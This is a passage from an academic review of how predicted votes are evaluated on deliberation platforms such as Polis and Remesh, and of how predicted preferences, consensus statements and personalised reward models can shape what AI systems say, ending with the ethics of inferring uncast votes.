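A high hit ratio also doesn't require any knowledge of individuals. Polis fills each blank with the statement's average vote, which leaves every approval rate unchanged. This method would have a perfect hit ratio if the measure allowed fractional votes, even though it predicts the same vote for everyone on a given statement.

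**Consensus distortion** checks the approval rate within each group of participants. For each statement, Lequeu and colleagues compare each group's real approval rate with its predicted rate, take the largest difference, and then average these maximums over the statements. For example, suppose three political groups of equal size vote on a statement:

| Group | Real approval rate | Predicted approval rate | Difference |
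|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Centre | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Right | 20% | 40% | 20 points |

The overall approval rate is about 57% in both columns, so the statement could count as correctly predicted. But the gap between left and right shrinks from 70 points to 30, and the distortion is 20 points. In the opening example, where the model predicts 50% support in both groups, the distortion would be 50 points.

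**Community stability** measures whether people who voted alike are still grouped together after the missing votes are filled in. It includes only participants with at least ten votes. Lequeu and colleagues represent the recorded votes as a network of agree and disagree links, compress it, and group the participants by repeatedly merging the most similar clusters. They choose the number of clusters with the highest silhouette coefficient, then look for the same number of clusters in the completed matrix.

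They compare the two groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is based on how often the same pairs of people end up together. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that match no better than chance. If two large groups are equal in size and a share *e* of each moves to the other, the index is (1 − 2*e*)². Moving 10% of people lowers it to 0.64, and moving half lowers it to 0.

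### The benchmark and its results

Across their fourteen consultations, Lequeu and colleagues compared:

- user-based and statement-based collaborative filtering
- plain factorization
- STUMP
- SBGCL, the signed-graph network
- a nearest-neighbour method, which copies the participant's vote on the statement with the most similar text embedding
- Qwen3-8B, prompted with each participant's votes, on three consultations only

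They ran the nearest-neighbour method with each of the two text models they used for STUMP.

For each learned model, they kept the version with the best balanced accuracy on the 15% of votes reserved for choosing settings. They then measured balanced accuracy and consensus distortion on another 15% reserved for the final test, and the hit ratio and community stability on the whole completed matrix.

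SBGCL, the model with the highest balanced accuracy, ranked only fifth on the hit ratio, fifth on community stability and sixth on consensus distortion. Both kinds of collaborative filtering also had high balanced accuracy but did worst on almost every other measure, although one had the best community stability. The nearest-neighbour methods did well on the hit ratio and distortion, but had limited balanced accuracy and the lowest stability. Lequeu and colleagues consider STUMP the best compromise because it was only slightly less accurate than SBGCL but distorted the results much less.

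None of the methods did well enough for an organiser to take the completed matrix at face value:

- **Hit ratio:** No model scored above 0.95 on any consultation.
- **Consensus distortion:** The lowest average was 21.7 points, from plain factorization. A statement with 60% support in the worst-predicted group might appear to have 38% or 82%.
- **Community stability:** The best average was 22.9 out of 100. With two large groups of equal size, that would mean about 26% of people had moved to the wrong group, compared with 50% for a random division.

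The hit ratio result is especially striking for the German tax debate, which has the fewest missing votes to predict. A statement in this debate has about 650 real votes, which the completed matrix keeps, and 400 predicted votes. If 80% of the real votes are agree votes, the approval rate among the predicted votes can be off by about 8 points in either direction before the statement counts as a miss. If the real votes came from a random sample of participants, the true approval rates would fall inside the intervals more than 99% of the time, so 0.95 is a lenient standard for this consultation.

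Some of this failure may come from rounding the predictions. If a model gives all 400 people a 70% chance of agreeing, rounding produces 400 agree votes and the statement becomes a miss, even if the probabilities are right. Choosing models by balanced accuracy could cause errors in the other direction. When most votes are agree votes, a model can improve its balanced accuracy by predicting more disagree votes, which lowers the completed approval rates. Averaging the models' probabilities would be a simple test of how much of the distortion comes from rounding.

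### How closely accuracy is related to distortion

Balanced accuracy explained 5% of the variance in the hit ratio, 14% in community stability and 13% in consensus distortion between political groups. Lequeu and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model preserves collective opinion.

These percentages may understate the relationship, because each data point is one model on one consultation, and consultations differ in ways that affect the measures regardless of the model. For example, statements in the campus protests consultation have far fewer votes than those in Bowling Green, so their Wilson intervals are much wider and easier to hit. Combining all fourteen consultations could therefore hide the relationship, even if the more accurate model always had the higher hit ratio within each one.

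SBGCL's rankings are more useful to an organiser choosing a model for one consultation, because they compare models on data from the same consultation. They show that the most accurate model is not always the one that distorts least, but results for one model are not enough to tell how often accuracy and low distortion conflict.

### Age, gender and politics

Three of the consultations record participants' characteristics: the Remesh consultation on campus protests, the Remesh consultation on the right to assemble, and the German tax debate. All three include age, gender and politics. The campus protests data also include education, income, religion and the type of area where people live. Lequeu and colleagues ignored groups with fewer than 25 members.

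They added two measures of fairness between groups. Minimum balanced accuracy is the balanced accuracy for the group that the model predicts worst. The equalized odds ratio compares groups on the share of agree votes that the model correctly predicts as agree and the share of disagree votes that it wrongly predicts as agree. For each share, it divides the lowest group's value by the highest group's, then takes the smaller of the two results.

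Suppose a model correctly predicts 90% of the left's agree votes and 81% of the right's, a ratio of 0.9. It also wrongly predicts "agree" for 20% of the left's disagree votes and 40% of the right's, a ratio of 0.5. The equalized odds ratio is the smaller of the two, 0.5. A ratio of 1 means that the model makes each kind of error at the same rate in every group. A model that predicts "agree" for everyone also has a ratio of 1.

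As expected, minimum balanced accuracy was strongly correlated with overall balanced accuracy. SBGCL again performed worse than other models on the measures that compare groups by age, gender and politics. Prediction accuracy also differed between languages in the Future of Europe consultation. A platform that chose SBGCL for its overall accuracy could therefore serve some groups noticeably worse than others, but some of the groups are very small, so the differences need to be interpreted carefully.

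### More votes per person

If missing data caused the distortion, more votes per participant should reduce it. In an experiment on the same three consultations, Lequeu and colleagues gave the models between 1 and 16 votes per participant or all the available votes. Balanced accuracy, minimum balanced accuracy and consensus distortion improved steadily with more votes. The hit ratio, the equalized odds ratio and community stability hardly changed, and stability stayed between 0 and 18 out of 100.

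They take this as a sign that several of the models' limitations are structural and not due to a lack of votes. This is plausible for the hit ratio, because rounding still causes errors when a model has more votes to learn from. But participants in the Remesh consultations voted on only a tiny share of the statements, so "all available votes" is still very few. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if people voted on half the statements. It also can't show whether the models fail to preserve the groups or the measure is too noisy to detect an improvement.

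### When the recorded rate is biased

The Wilson interval assumes that the recorded votes are a random sample of the votes everyone would cast. This is roughly true of Remesh, which chooses statements at random, but Polis usually favours statements that have already drawn agreement.

Suppose two statements each have 60% support, but by chance eight of the first ten voters agree with the first statement and only four of the first ten agree with the second. If nobody passes and both statements separate the groups equally well, the formula Gelauff took from the source code gives the first statement (9/5)² = 3.24 times the priority of the second. More people then vote on the first statement, and its approval rate moves back towards 60%. Few people see the second, so its rate may stay near 40%. Recorded rates are therefore too low on average, and a model that correctly predicts 60% is more likely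 to be marked wrong.

Timing has a similar effect. In the largest conversation Gelauff studied, run by the German political movement Aufstehen, 26% of the responses came in the first 24 hours. Most people never return after their first session, so a statement submitted on the second day gets votes mainly from people who arrived later. Its recorded approval rate therefore mainly reflects the views of latecomers, which may differ from those of the movement's early supporters.

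Consensus distortion avoids this problem by comparing predictions with held-out votes in the same cells. But its results may not hold for blank cells.

Researchers could take a complete set of real votes, hide most of them, fill them in with a model and compare the result with the originals. The 174 complete five-person matrices in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* would allow a rough check of approval rates, but they are too small to check opinion groups.

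### When the groups were never stable

A low community stability score could mean that a model failed to preserve real groups, or that the original groups were unreliable. Most pairs of participants in the campus protests consultation share no votes, so clusters there may partly reflect which statements people happened to see. Once a model fills in the missing votes, that pattern disappears and the clusters change, which may be an improvement. The silhouette method also always produces at least two clusters, so if a population has no real groups, the score compares one arbitrary division with another.

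Polis provides evidence that the same votes can produce different groups. It updates its groups throughout a conversation, starting each update from the previous result. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, keeping Polis's other rules. His number matched the reported one in 70 of 112 conversations, was higher in 33 and was lower in nine. He doesn't claim that his numbers are more correct. He also couldn't reproduce the reported group memberships from the exported data. Different random starting points gave identical results in 97.8% of cases, so how the conversation developed seems to matter more.

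The groups also depend on the choice of data and method. The conversations that Gelauff studied contain 180,944 votes on statements that organisers later rejected. Polis ignores these votes when it forms groups, so a researcher who uses every exported vote starts from different data. Polis also compresses the votes with principal component analysis, which *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* notes is not designed for yes-or-no data. Lequeu and colleagues use a different method, so their groups may differ from those a Polis organiser would see.

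A fairer test would first measure how stable the groups are without any predictions. Researchers could split each person's recorded votes into two random halves, group people using each half, and compare the two groupings. If the groupings matched with a score of only 25 out of 100, a model that scored 22.9 would be doing nearly as well as the data allow, but if they scored 80, the model's low score would clearly be due to its prediction errors.

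### When groups are small

Measuring consensus distortion requires enough held-out votes to calculate each group's approval rate on each statement. In the campus protests consultation, holding out 15% of the votes gives about 910 votes for 1,020 statements, or less than one per statement. The consultation on the right to assemble has about the same number per statement. Only the German tax debate has plenty, with about 97 per statement.

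When a group has one held-out vote on a statement, its real approval rate can only be 0% or 100%. The distortion is 0 points if the model predicts that vote correctly and 100 if it doesn't. Averaged over many such statements, consensus distortion equals the model's error rate, so an average of 21.7 points could come from a model that predicts 78% of these votes correctly. Lequeu and colleagues restrict the average to eligible statements, but if the votes fall on statements at random, requiring even five held-out votes would leave only two or three of the 1,020 statements on campus protests.

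This may also help explain why distortion was so weakly related to balanced accuracy. If distortion mostly reflects the plain error rate in the Remesh consultations, a model that predicts "agree" too often could have low distortion despite poor balanced accuracy. The distortion results are more informative for the German tax debate than for the other two consultations.

Comparisons of error rates between groups have a related problem. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that common measures of the gap between groups are too large on average when the groups are small. Chance makes the model look better for some groups and worse for others, and measures based on the highest and lowest results pick out these extremes.

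For example, a group of 25 people in the campus protests consultation has about 74 held-out votes. If a fifth of them are disagree votes, the group has about 15. If a model has a 40% chance of mistaking a disagree vote for an agree vote in each of four such groups, the highest and lowest measured error rates will typically differ by about 26 percentage points, such as 8 out of 15 in one group and 4 out of 15 in another. With those rates, the equalized odds ratio would be at most 0.5, even though the model is equally likely to make this mistake in every group.

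The measured variance between groups equals, on average, the real variance plus the average sampling variance of the groups' results, so researchers can correct the bias by estimating the sampling variance and subtracting it. Lum and colleagues also correct for the extra noise from bootstrapping, which calculates intervals by resampling the data. On a US income dataset, standard measures showed statistically significant differences between groups, but these were no longer significant after the correction. Measures based on a maximum have no equally simple formula for the bias, so a benchmark with groups of 25 people would do better to report the corrected variance alongside the result for the worst-served group.

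## How can predicted preferences change what an AI system says?

An AI system can write several drafts and pick the one people are most likely to approve, or developers can train it on predicted preferences so that it writes such text directly. When people want different things, the rule for combining their preferences can change which text ranks highest.

### Choosing between drafts

Suppose an assistant has three drafts of an answer to a medical question. X names the likely illness, Y explains the possible causes and says when to see a doctor, and Z only says to see a doctor. Six people want a freer assistant and four want a more cautious one. A model predicts each person's chance of approving each draft:

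| Draft | Group of six | Group of four | Mean over ten people | Lower of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Y | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Z | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.10 |

X has the highest mean, by 0.62 to 0.60, but Y wins if only the worst-off group counts. If the assistant can show two drafts and each person's score is for the one they prefer, X and Z have the highest average, 0.92, compared with 0.78 for X and Y.

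The mean and the worst-off rule are the two ends of a family of rules from welfare economics:

*W* = [(1/*n*) Σ *u*ᵢ^(1−*α*)]^(1/(1−*α*))

Here *u*ᵢ is person *i*'s predicted approval, *n* is the number of people and *α* measures aversion to inequality. With *α* = 0 the formula gives the mean, and as *α* grows it approaches the lowest approval. The formula is undefined at *α* = 1, so the rule there uses the *n*th root of the product of all the approvals. In the example, *α* = 0.2 is enough to put Y ahead, by 0.600 to 0.597.

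X's lead under the mean is also small enough for ordinary prediction errors to reverse. If the larger group's real chance of approving X is 0.86 instead of 0.90, X's mean drops to 0.596 and Y should have won. In the benchmark by Lequeu and colleagues, every method's average error for the worst-predicted group was far larger than this 0.04 error. An error that affects every draft alike does less harm. If the model moved all six predictions halfway towards 0.50, X would still lead, by 0.56 to 0.55. Y's lead under the worst-off rule is safer, since its lowest figure is 0.40 above X's.

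### Consensus statements for small groups

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) used predicted preferences to help groups of four or five people in the UK find common ground on political questions, such as whether to lower speed limits. Each participant wrote an opinion, and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, drafted 16 statements from those opinions. A reward model then predicted how much each participant would agree with each draft, and the system picked the draft with the highest mean predicted agreement.

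The reward model scores a draft statement for one person, using the question and that person's opinion. To train it, Bakker and colleagues had each participant rate six statements on a seven-point scale, which gives up to 15 pairs per question. They dropped unreliable raters and pairs whose ratings differed by one point or less, leaving 10,434 pairs. They show the reward model's held-out accuracy in a chart but don't state the figure. The model beat six simple baselines, such as picking the longest draft or the one that shares the most words with the opinion, and a second round of training raised its accuracy by about one percentage point.

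Choosing between drafts helped on questions that divided a group:

| System | Statements less divisive than the original proposal | Rounds with a statement everyone accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, best of 16 drafts | 65.6% | 40.8% |
| Fine-tuned model, one draft | 58.8% | 31.9% |
| Chinchilla, prompted with examples | 53.1% | 31.6% |
| Chinchilla, prompted without examples | 54.6% | 33.8% |

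The same fine-tuned model wrote the statements in the first two rows, so the difference between them comes from using predicted preferences. The 95% intervals for 40.8% and 31.9% overlap slightly, but a regression on all the agreement ratings favoured the best-of-16 system (p = 0.011).

Bakker and colleagues also compared each participant's favourite machine statement with their favourite opinion by another participant. Participants preferred the machine statement 65% of the time, or 59.5% on topics absent from training. This comparison gives the machine an advantage, because people had written their opinions to express their own views, not to find consensus.

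The statements seem to reflect the particular people in the group. The system sometimes left out one or two people's opinions without telling anyone, and those people rated their agreement with the statements 0.47 points lower than the others did. Their ratings of the writing's quality did not reliably differ.

Changing the aggregation rule, however, had no reliable benefit. Statements chosen for the least satisfied member got lower minimum ratings than statements chosen by the mean. Bakker and colleagues suggest that choosing by the mean already raises the lowest ratings, which leaves the other rule little room to improve them.

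The training method may also be partly responsible. Pairwise comparisons don't show how satisfied one person is compared with another. Adding 0.5 to all of one person's scores would change neither that person's predicted comparisons nor which draft has the highest mean, but it could change who counts as worst off. If the figures in the example were scores of this kind, adding 0.5 to the smaller group's scores would raise X's minimum to 0.7 and leave Y's at 0.6, so the worst-off rule would select X instead. The researchers assume "for simplicity" that scores are comparable between people. A model trained on agree and disagree votes has less of this problem because it predicts everyone's chance of agreeing on the same scale.

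Picking the draft with the highest predicted support also tends to overstate that support, because the winner's score is often too high by chance. If 16 drafts were equally good and the errors in their predicted means were independent, with a standard deviation of five points, the winner's score would be about nine points too high on average. A developer should therefore ask people about the chosen draft before reporting how much support it has.

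The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024, develops the same design. Participants criticise a first group statement, and the system writes a revised one. Its reward model ranks the drafts for each participant. The system then combines these rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares drafts two at a time. The rule uses only rankings, so it doesn't need to compare one person's score with another's. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

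### Choosing several statements

A single statement may be unable to represent a divided population. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues choose a slate of several statements so that every sufficiently large group has one that represents it. They query a language model in two ways. In a discriminative query, they ask it to estimate how much a given person would agree with a given statement, which is a form of vote prediction. In a generative query, they ask it to write a new statement that a given number of people in a set would all rate highly.

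With *n* people and *k* statements, each statement has to represent about *n*/*k* people. For each statement, the process looks at how much its *n*/*k*-th most enthusiastic supporter likes it, and picks the statement where that level is highest. It assigns this statement to its *n*/*k* strongest supporters, removes those people, and repeats the search among the rest.

In the example, choosing two statements for ten people means each statement represents five. X is chosen first because its fifth-highest approval is 0.90, and five members of the larger group are then removed. That leaves one member of the larger group and the four people who want a cautious assistant. All five approve Y at 0.60, but the one from the larger group approves Z at only 0.10, so Y is chosen second. The final slate is X and Y, whereas maximising average approval selected X and Z.

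This follows from the process's guarantee, called balanced justified representation. If *n*/*k* or more people all rate some other statement at or above a certain level, at least one of them already has an assigned statement that they rate that highly. Four people out of ten are too few to claim one of two statements. With three statements, each represents only three or four people, and Z is the first choice.

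The guarantee is exact only if the language model answers both kinds of query perfectly, so Fish, Gölz and colleagues also checked the results with people. In a trial about how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 people felt "mostly" or "perfectly" represented by a slate of five statements. In a later trial about abortion, 84 of 100 felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented. Having five statements to choose from may partly explain these high figures. An assistant could use such a slate when someone asks about a disputed issue, but it can't follow both X and Z when it has to decide whether to name an illness.

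### Learning a region of agreement

A developer may want to know which answers people would accept, including ones that nobody has written yet. In *Probably Approximately Consensus*, Blair, Armstrong and colleagues (2026) study how to learn a region of acceptable positions from votes on a sample of statements. They assume that opinions lie on a line and that each voter approves of every position within one interval and none outside it.

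If *k* of *n* voters approve a position, its net agreement is 2*k* − *n*. The method looks for the interval with the highest total net agreement over the sampled statements. Frequently discussed topics have more statements, so they count for more. This weighting is meant to stop the method from choosing platitudes that everyone accepts and nobody discusses, but near-identical statements could distort the result, as they can on a Polis map.

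The five people in the earlier medical consultation each approve statements less than 0.6 from their own position. Statement A has two supporters, B three, C three and D two, so their net agreement (supporters minus opponents) is −1, 1, 1 and −1. The interval with the highest total net agreement runs from B, at −0.3, to C, at 0.4. A short algorithm finds it by moving along the line, adding up the scores and restarting whenever the total falls below zero.

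But most of the five would reject some positions inside that interval. Only Ben and Chloe approve a statement at −0.15, and only Chloe and Dev approve one at 0.25. Four statements are too few to reveal this, and Blair, Armstrong and colleagues prove how many would be enough. To estimate every interval's average score to within *ε*, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, it is sufficient to sample this many statements:

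*m* ≥ (32*n*²/*ε*²) × [2 ln(32*en*/*ε*) + ln(12*e*) + ln(1/*δ*)]

For 100 voters, an error of 10 net votes and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 64,000 statements, and every person must vote on each one. Even then, the chosen interval could score up to 20 net votes below the best one. The bound is very conservative, and in simulations far fewer statements usually gave equally good results.

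The more useful result is a method for choosing which statements to ask each voter about. Once a voter has approved one statement, the software can find each end of their interval by repeatedly halving the range of statements still in doubt. With 100,000 ordered statements, this took slightly more than 30 questions per voter. Asking a random subset of voters about every statement worked much worse, and the quality of the chosen region fell quickly.

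The halving method depends on people answering consistently. If someone misreads one statement and rejects it, the search excludes everything beyond it and records too narrow an interval. The simulations also placed every voter at random on a single line, while real opinions vary along several dimensions. Blair, Armstrong and colleagues suggest that an AI developer could use a learned region to filter a model's answers or to reward the model during training, but they haven't yet tested the method on real votes.

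### Are widely approved statements just vague?

A system that searches for broad support might learn to write vague statements. For example, "The assistant should handle medical questions responsibly" could win approval from two groups because each reads it differently. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested whether ambiguous statements attract support across groups.

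Ambiguity is measured by asking a varied panel whether a statement permits or prohibits particular cases. If the average verdict on a case is *x*, where 1 means permitted and 0 means prohibited, the disagreement score is 4*x*(1 − *x*). An even split gives 1, a 90–10 split gives 0.36 and a unanimous verdict gives 0. A statement's ambiguity is its average score over all the cases. Language models wrote the cases and played the panel members.

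The researchers compared this measure with votes in four Polis conversations, one about Uber in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. They defined cross-group support as the lower of the two opinion groups' approval rates, the same quantity as in the worst-off rule. In their main analysis, ambiguity had no significant relationship with cross-group support in any of the four conversations. When they varied the minimum number of votes per statement, no conversation showed a stable positive relationship.

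They found a similar result in the Habermas Machine data, among groups that started with people on both sides. More ambiguous statements got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more neutral or "slightly agree" ones. The share of people who disagreed barely changed, so vagueness seems to have reduced enthusiasm without winning over opponents. Much of this drop would not show up in Polis, which records strong and slight agreement as the same vote.

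This is reassuring, but the measure is too noisy to rule out a modest effect. It correlated at 0.48 with human panels' ambiguity scores for 20 university speech policies, and Dong and colleagues did not check it against human ratings on the Polis or Habermas data. If it is equally noisy there, a true correlation of 0.3 between ambiguity and support would appear as about 0.14. Also, the people who wrote the Polis statements were not rewarded for approval. A model trained to maximise predicted approval might learn kinds of vagueness that those people didn't use, so developers should measure ambiguity again after training.

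### Giving each person a reward function

Chatbots usually answer one person at a time, so they don't always need a single answer for everyone. A developer can put a person vector inside the reward model so that it scores the same answer differently for each user. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that one user supplies too little data to train a separate reward model, so these methods place everyone's reward in a shared space with few dimensions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls one of them, *PAL*, a natural analogue of "representation learning for electorates".

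*PAL* represents each person as a mixture of a few typical people, or prototypes. In its distance version, the score that person *u* gives to answer *y* is:

*r*ᵤ(*y*) = −‖*f*(*y*) − *f*(*a*ᵤ)‖², where *a*ᵤ = Σ *w*ᵤₖ*p*ₖ

Each *p*ₖ is a prototype's ideal point, the person's weights *w*ᵤₖ add up to 1, and *f* is a learned map like the projection in earlier methods. Suppose two prototypes are at −1 and 1, *f* leaves its input unchanged, and someone has weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Their ideal point is −0.4. An answer at −0.5 scores −0.01 and one at 0.5 scores −0.81, so the person has a 69% chance of preferring the first. To place a new person, the method keeps the prototypes and *f* fixed and learns only that person's weights from a few comparisons.

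Personalisation works well on data with disagreement built in. In a test that added colour filters to images and simulated two groups with opposite tastes, the personalised model was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a single shared model. On real people's comparisons of Reddit summaries, accuracy for people in the training data barely changed with the number of prototypes, at 59.3% with one, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. Accuracy for new people was between 59.2% and 59.5%, but they all received the same average ideal point, so that test involved no personalisation.

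Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use a formula closer to STUMP's:

*r*ᵤ(*y*) = *w*ᵤ · *Ae*(*y*)

Here *e*(*y*) is the embedding of an answer and its prompt, and *A* converts it into a few basic rewards, which might correspond to brevity or warmth. The person's weights *w*ᵤ are nonnegative and add up to 1. The researchers tested the method on PRISM, a collection of feedback on chatbot conversations from 1,500 people in 75 countries. They reported 71.0% accuracy for 643 people who were not in the training data, with about four examples each, compared with 61.0% for a single reward model trained on everyone.

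That result should no longer be relied on. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found a formatting bug in the released code. It put brackets and quotation marks around the answers people had rejected but not around the ones they had chosen, so a model could identify the chosen answer from the formatting alone. After they fixed the bug, held-out accuracy in their tests fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the original reward model. They report that private correspondence with the LoRe team indicates the bug affected the published figures too.

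Their own method splits each person's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal part:

*r*ᵤ(*y*) = *e*(*y*) · *V*(*w̄* + *δ*ᵤ)

*V* contains the basic rewards, *w̄* is the shared part and *δ*ᵤ is the person's difference from it. Weights can be negative, so one person can reward what another penalises. Setting every *δ*ᵤ to zero removes the personal part. In Community Alignment, another dataset of people's choices between AI answers, this made no measurable difference, changing accuracy by less than a tenth of a point for 200 people with a median of 225 comparisons each. For 60 new people, learning a personal part from five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and learning it from 50 produced no gain. The shared part alone was 2.9 points more accurate than the original reward model for those new people. The personal part had no reliable benefit on PRISM either.

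The method can detect personal preferences when they are strong. In simulated data with opposed tastes, a person's own reward was 40 points more accurate than someone else's. Eldagla and colleagues point out that real preferences could be weaker or take a form their method can't represent. The data may also contain too little disagreement. Two answers to the same question often differ mainly in quality, and people who disagree about politics may still prefer the clearer one. *PAL* warns that companies often train the people who compare answers to follow a rubric, which removes differences in their judgments. In one of its image datasets, users agreed on 94% of the pairs they had in common.

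*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) tries to address the shortage of data per person by representing each person as a range of possible positions, which narrows as evidence accumulates. The method also moves its predictions closer to 50% when the basic rewards conflict. Suppose one reward scores an answer 2 points higher than the alternative, another scores it 1 point lower, and a person gives the two rewards equal weight. The average is 0.5, which would normally mean a 62% chance that the person prefers the answer, but this method lowers it to 59%.

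Lee, Kweon and colleagues report that their method beat both LoRe and *PAL* on new users in three benchmarks, including PRISM. Their paper appeared seven months before the bug was reported, so the comparison is worth repeating on checked data. *P-GenRM* (2026) applies the preferences of groups of similar users to new users, and *One Adapts to Any* (2026) tests how well a reward model adapts to new users from a few examples. For either method, the shared-part test would show how much of the accuracy comes from personalization.

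Personal rewards also don't settle the collective question. They let an assistant give X to the group of six and Z to the group of four, but someone still has to decide whether an assistant should ever name an illness to a person who can't see a doctor.

### Public votes and company rules

AI companies have so far used public votes mainly to write rules. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The participants cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements on Polis. The organisers selected statements with support across opinion groups, turned them into a "constitution" of written principles, and trained a language model to follow it.

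*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) compares a model trained on a publicly sourced constitution with one trained on a constitution written by Anthropic. The two models were about equally capable, helpful and harmless, but the publicly sourced one showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions. The project connected public votes to a model's behaviour, but it used recorded votes and didn't test whether predicted votes would have produced a better constitution. It also didn't measure whether the voters approved of the model's answers.

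OpenAI's collective alignment survey led the company to change parts of its Model Spec. The model still has to be trained to follow a revised rule, and people can approve of a rule but dislike the answers it produces. For example, someone might vote for "be honest about uncertainty" and then be annoyed by an assistant that qualifies every sentence.

*The urban right to AI* (2026), a dissertation on public space, fine-tunes the image generator Stable Diffusion XL on people's comparisons of its images according to criteria a community had defined. It then counts how often people preferred the tuned model's images, preferred the original's or were neutral. The training method requires one winner per pair, so it reduces judgements on several criteria to a single label. An image that was better on one criterion and worse on another would count simply as better or worse.

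### Has better prediction produced better answers?

No published study appears to have tested whether better vote prediction leads to AI behaviour that the public approves of more. The consensus-statement experiment comes closest. Participants liked the system's statements more when it used predicted preferences, but the experiment didn't compare better and worse predictors. Bakker and colleagues also built a smaller version of the whole system, and groups preferred the large version's statements 59.4% of the time. The small version had both a weaker statement-writing model and a weaker reward model, so this result doesn't show how much prediction mattered.

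Researchers test most personalised reward models on old datasets, and Bose and colleagues note that the people in those datasets aren't available to judge new answers. Researchers therefore often use another AI model as the judge, and that model may favour majority tastes. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* warns that fine-tuning can also narrow a model's behaviour, even when the reward supports a broader range of answers.

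A direct test would keep the writer and the aggregation rule the same and change only the predictor. One version could use each draft's average popularity, another could use factorization, and a third could use a text model tuned on preferences. Participants would rate the chosen drafts without knowing which predictor was used, and the researchers would report ratings for each opinion group as well as the average. Different predictors would often lead to the same draft, so most of the evidence would come from cases where the chosen drafts differed.

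## When may a system infer a vote that a person did not cast?

Inferring a person's vote is easiest to defend when they took part in the consultation, they can replace the inferred vote with a real one, and nobody treats the result as a decision. The hardest case to defend is using an inferred vote to help make a decision that binds someone who never took part.

### Every blank gets treated somehow

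Nobody can read thousands of statements, so any summary of a large consultation has to either fill in missing votes or ignore them. Ignoring them is also a guess, because it assumes that people who didn't vote on a statement would have voted like those who did. Small and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this assumption on Polis: people who come early never see statements written later, and some opinion groups vote more than others.

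Suppose two groups have 100 members each, and 90% of the first group and 30% of the second support a statement, so its real support is 60%. If 60 members of the first group vote on it but only 20 of the second, the tally shows 60 agree votes out of 80, or 75%. Filling the blanks with the average vote leaves the figure at 75%. A model that correctly predicts three quarters of the missing agree votes and three quarters of the missing disagree votes brings it back to 60%. (The errors happen to cancel in the total, but they shrink the gap between the groups from 60 points to 44.)

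An organiser could also get 60% by averaging the two groups' approval rates, without predicting anyone's vote. This works only if the members who voted in each group resemble those who didn't, and Small and colleagues think that needs checking too.

A default that looks neutral can favour one side. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents write opinions and rank statements for absent users. When an agent adds a new statement, the software puts it in the middle of every existing ranking until the other agents update theirs. The new statement therefore starts out losing head-to-head to any statement that most agents had ranked in their top half, although the researchers call this placement unbiased.

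Missing votes also reflect how much time people have. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) notes that well-resourced groups are over-represented in consultations that take a lot of time. For someone who had time to cast only ten votes, a tested prediction of their other votes may be fairer than a tally that mostly reflects people with more time.

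### Is there a missing vote to find?

Revel and Pénigaud reject the assumption behind the case for inference, that each missing vote already exists and only needs to be discovered. They begin with Rousseau, who saw the general will as both the result of a majority vote under the right conditions and the decision each citizen would reach after reflection. This view requires reasonable people to end up close to agreement, and they argue that a century and a half of politics has shown that deep disagreement is permanent.

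Even complete and accurate preferences don't settle what a group wants. In one example, seven voters rank three options. Four rank them a, b, c, two rank them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, b, a. Option a has the most first places, but if a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, b wins by 9 points to 8.

Preferences also depend on how someone asks for them. A person may vote one way in secret and another way in public. Secrecy protects voters from pressure, and voting in public makes them accountable for their choice, so neither vote obviously shows their real preference.

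Revel and Pénigaud conclude that polls, elections and Polis maps can offer only "reasonable representations" of the collective will. Such a representation responds to real changes in opinion, but it is one interpretation among several and may be wrong. They compare it to a compass, which helps a group find its way without prescribing a route.

Finally, Revel and Pénigaud argue that if a government could claim that one representation captured exactly what the people want, it could silence its opponents in the name of a will they supposedly share. They therefore want to keep any representation of the public separate from the institutions that make decisions. Following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, they distinguish informal debate, where people discover problems and arguments, from parliaments and courts, which make decisions and have to justify them. In their view, predicted preferences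 can inform the debate but shouldn't determine the decisions.

Much of this argument also applies to votes that people did cast. Someone who taps "agree" after three seconds hasn't given a considered judgement either, and Revel and Pénigaud themselves describe voting on Polis as minimally reflective. Election results also depend on the procedure.

Their case against binding use is more specific to AI. Everyone can see how a ballot counts, but few people could check how a model turned their words into a preference, so they can't give informed consent to the result. A model can't be held accountable for a decision as an official can. People may also defer to a system that seems wiser than they are and stop contesting its results.

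### Amplifying participants or replacing them

Small and colleagues accept vote prediction as a way to amplify participants' voices, but not to replace the participants. They worry that accurate predictions will tempt organisers to skip the consultation. The model could then amplify existing biases, and the public could lose faith in the process. People would also lose the benefits of deliberating, such as understanding their neighbours and finding new leaders. The researchers accept fully simulated conversations only for purposes such as testing software and training facilitators.

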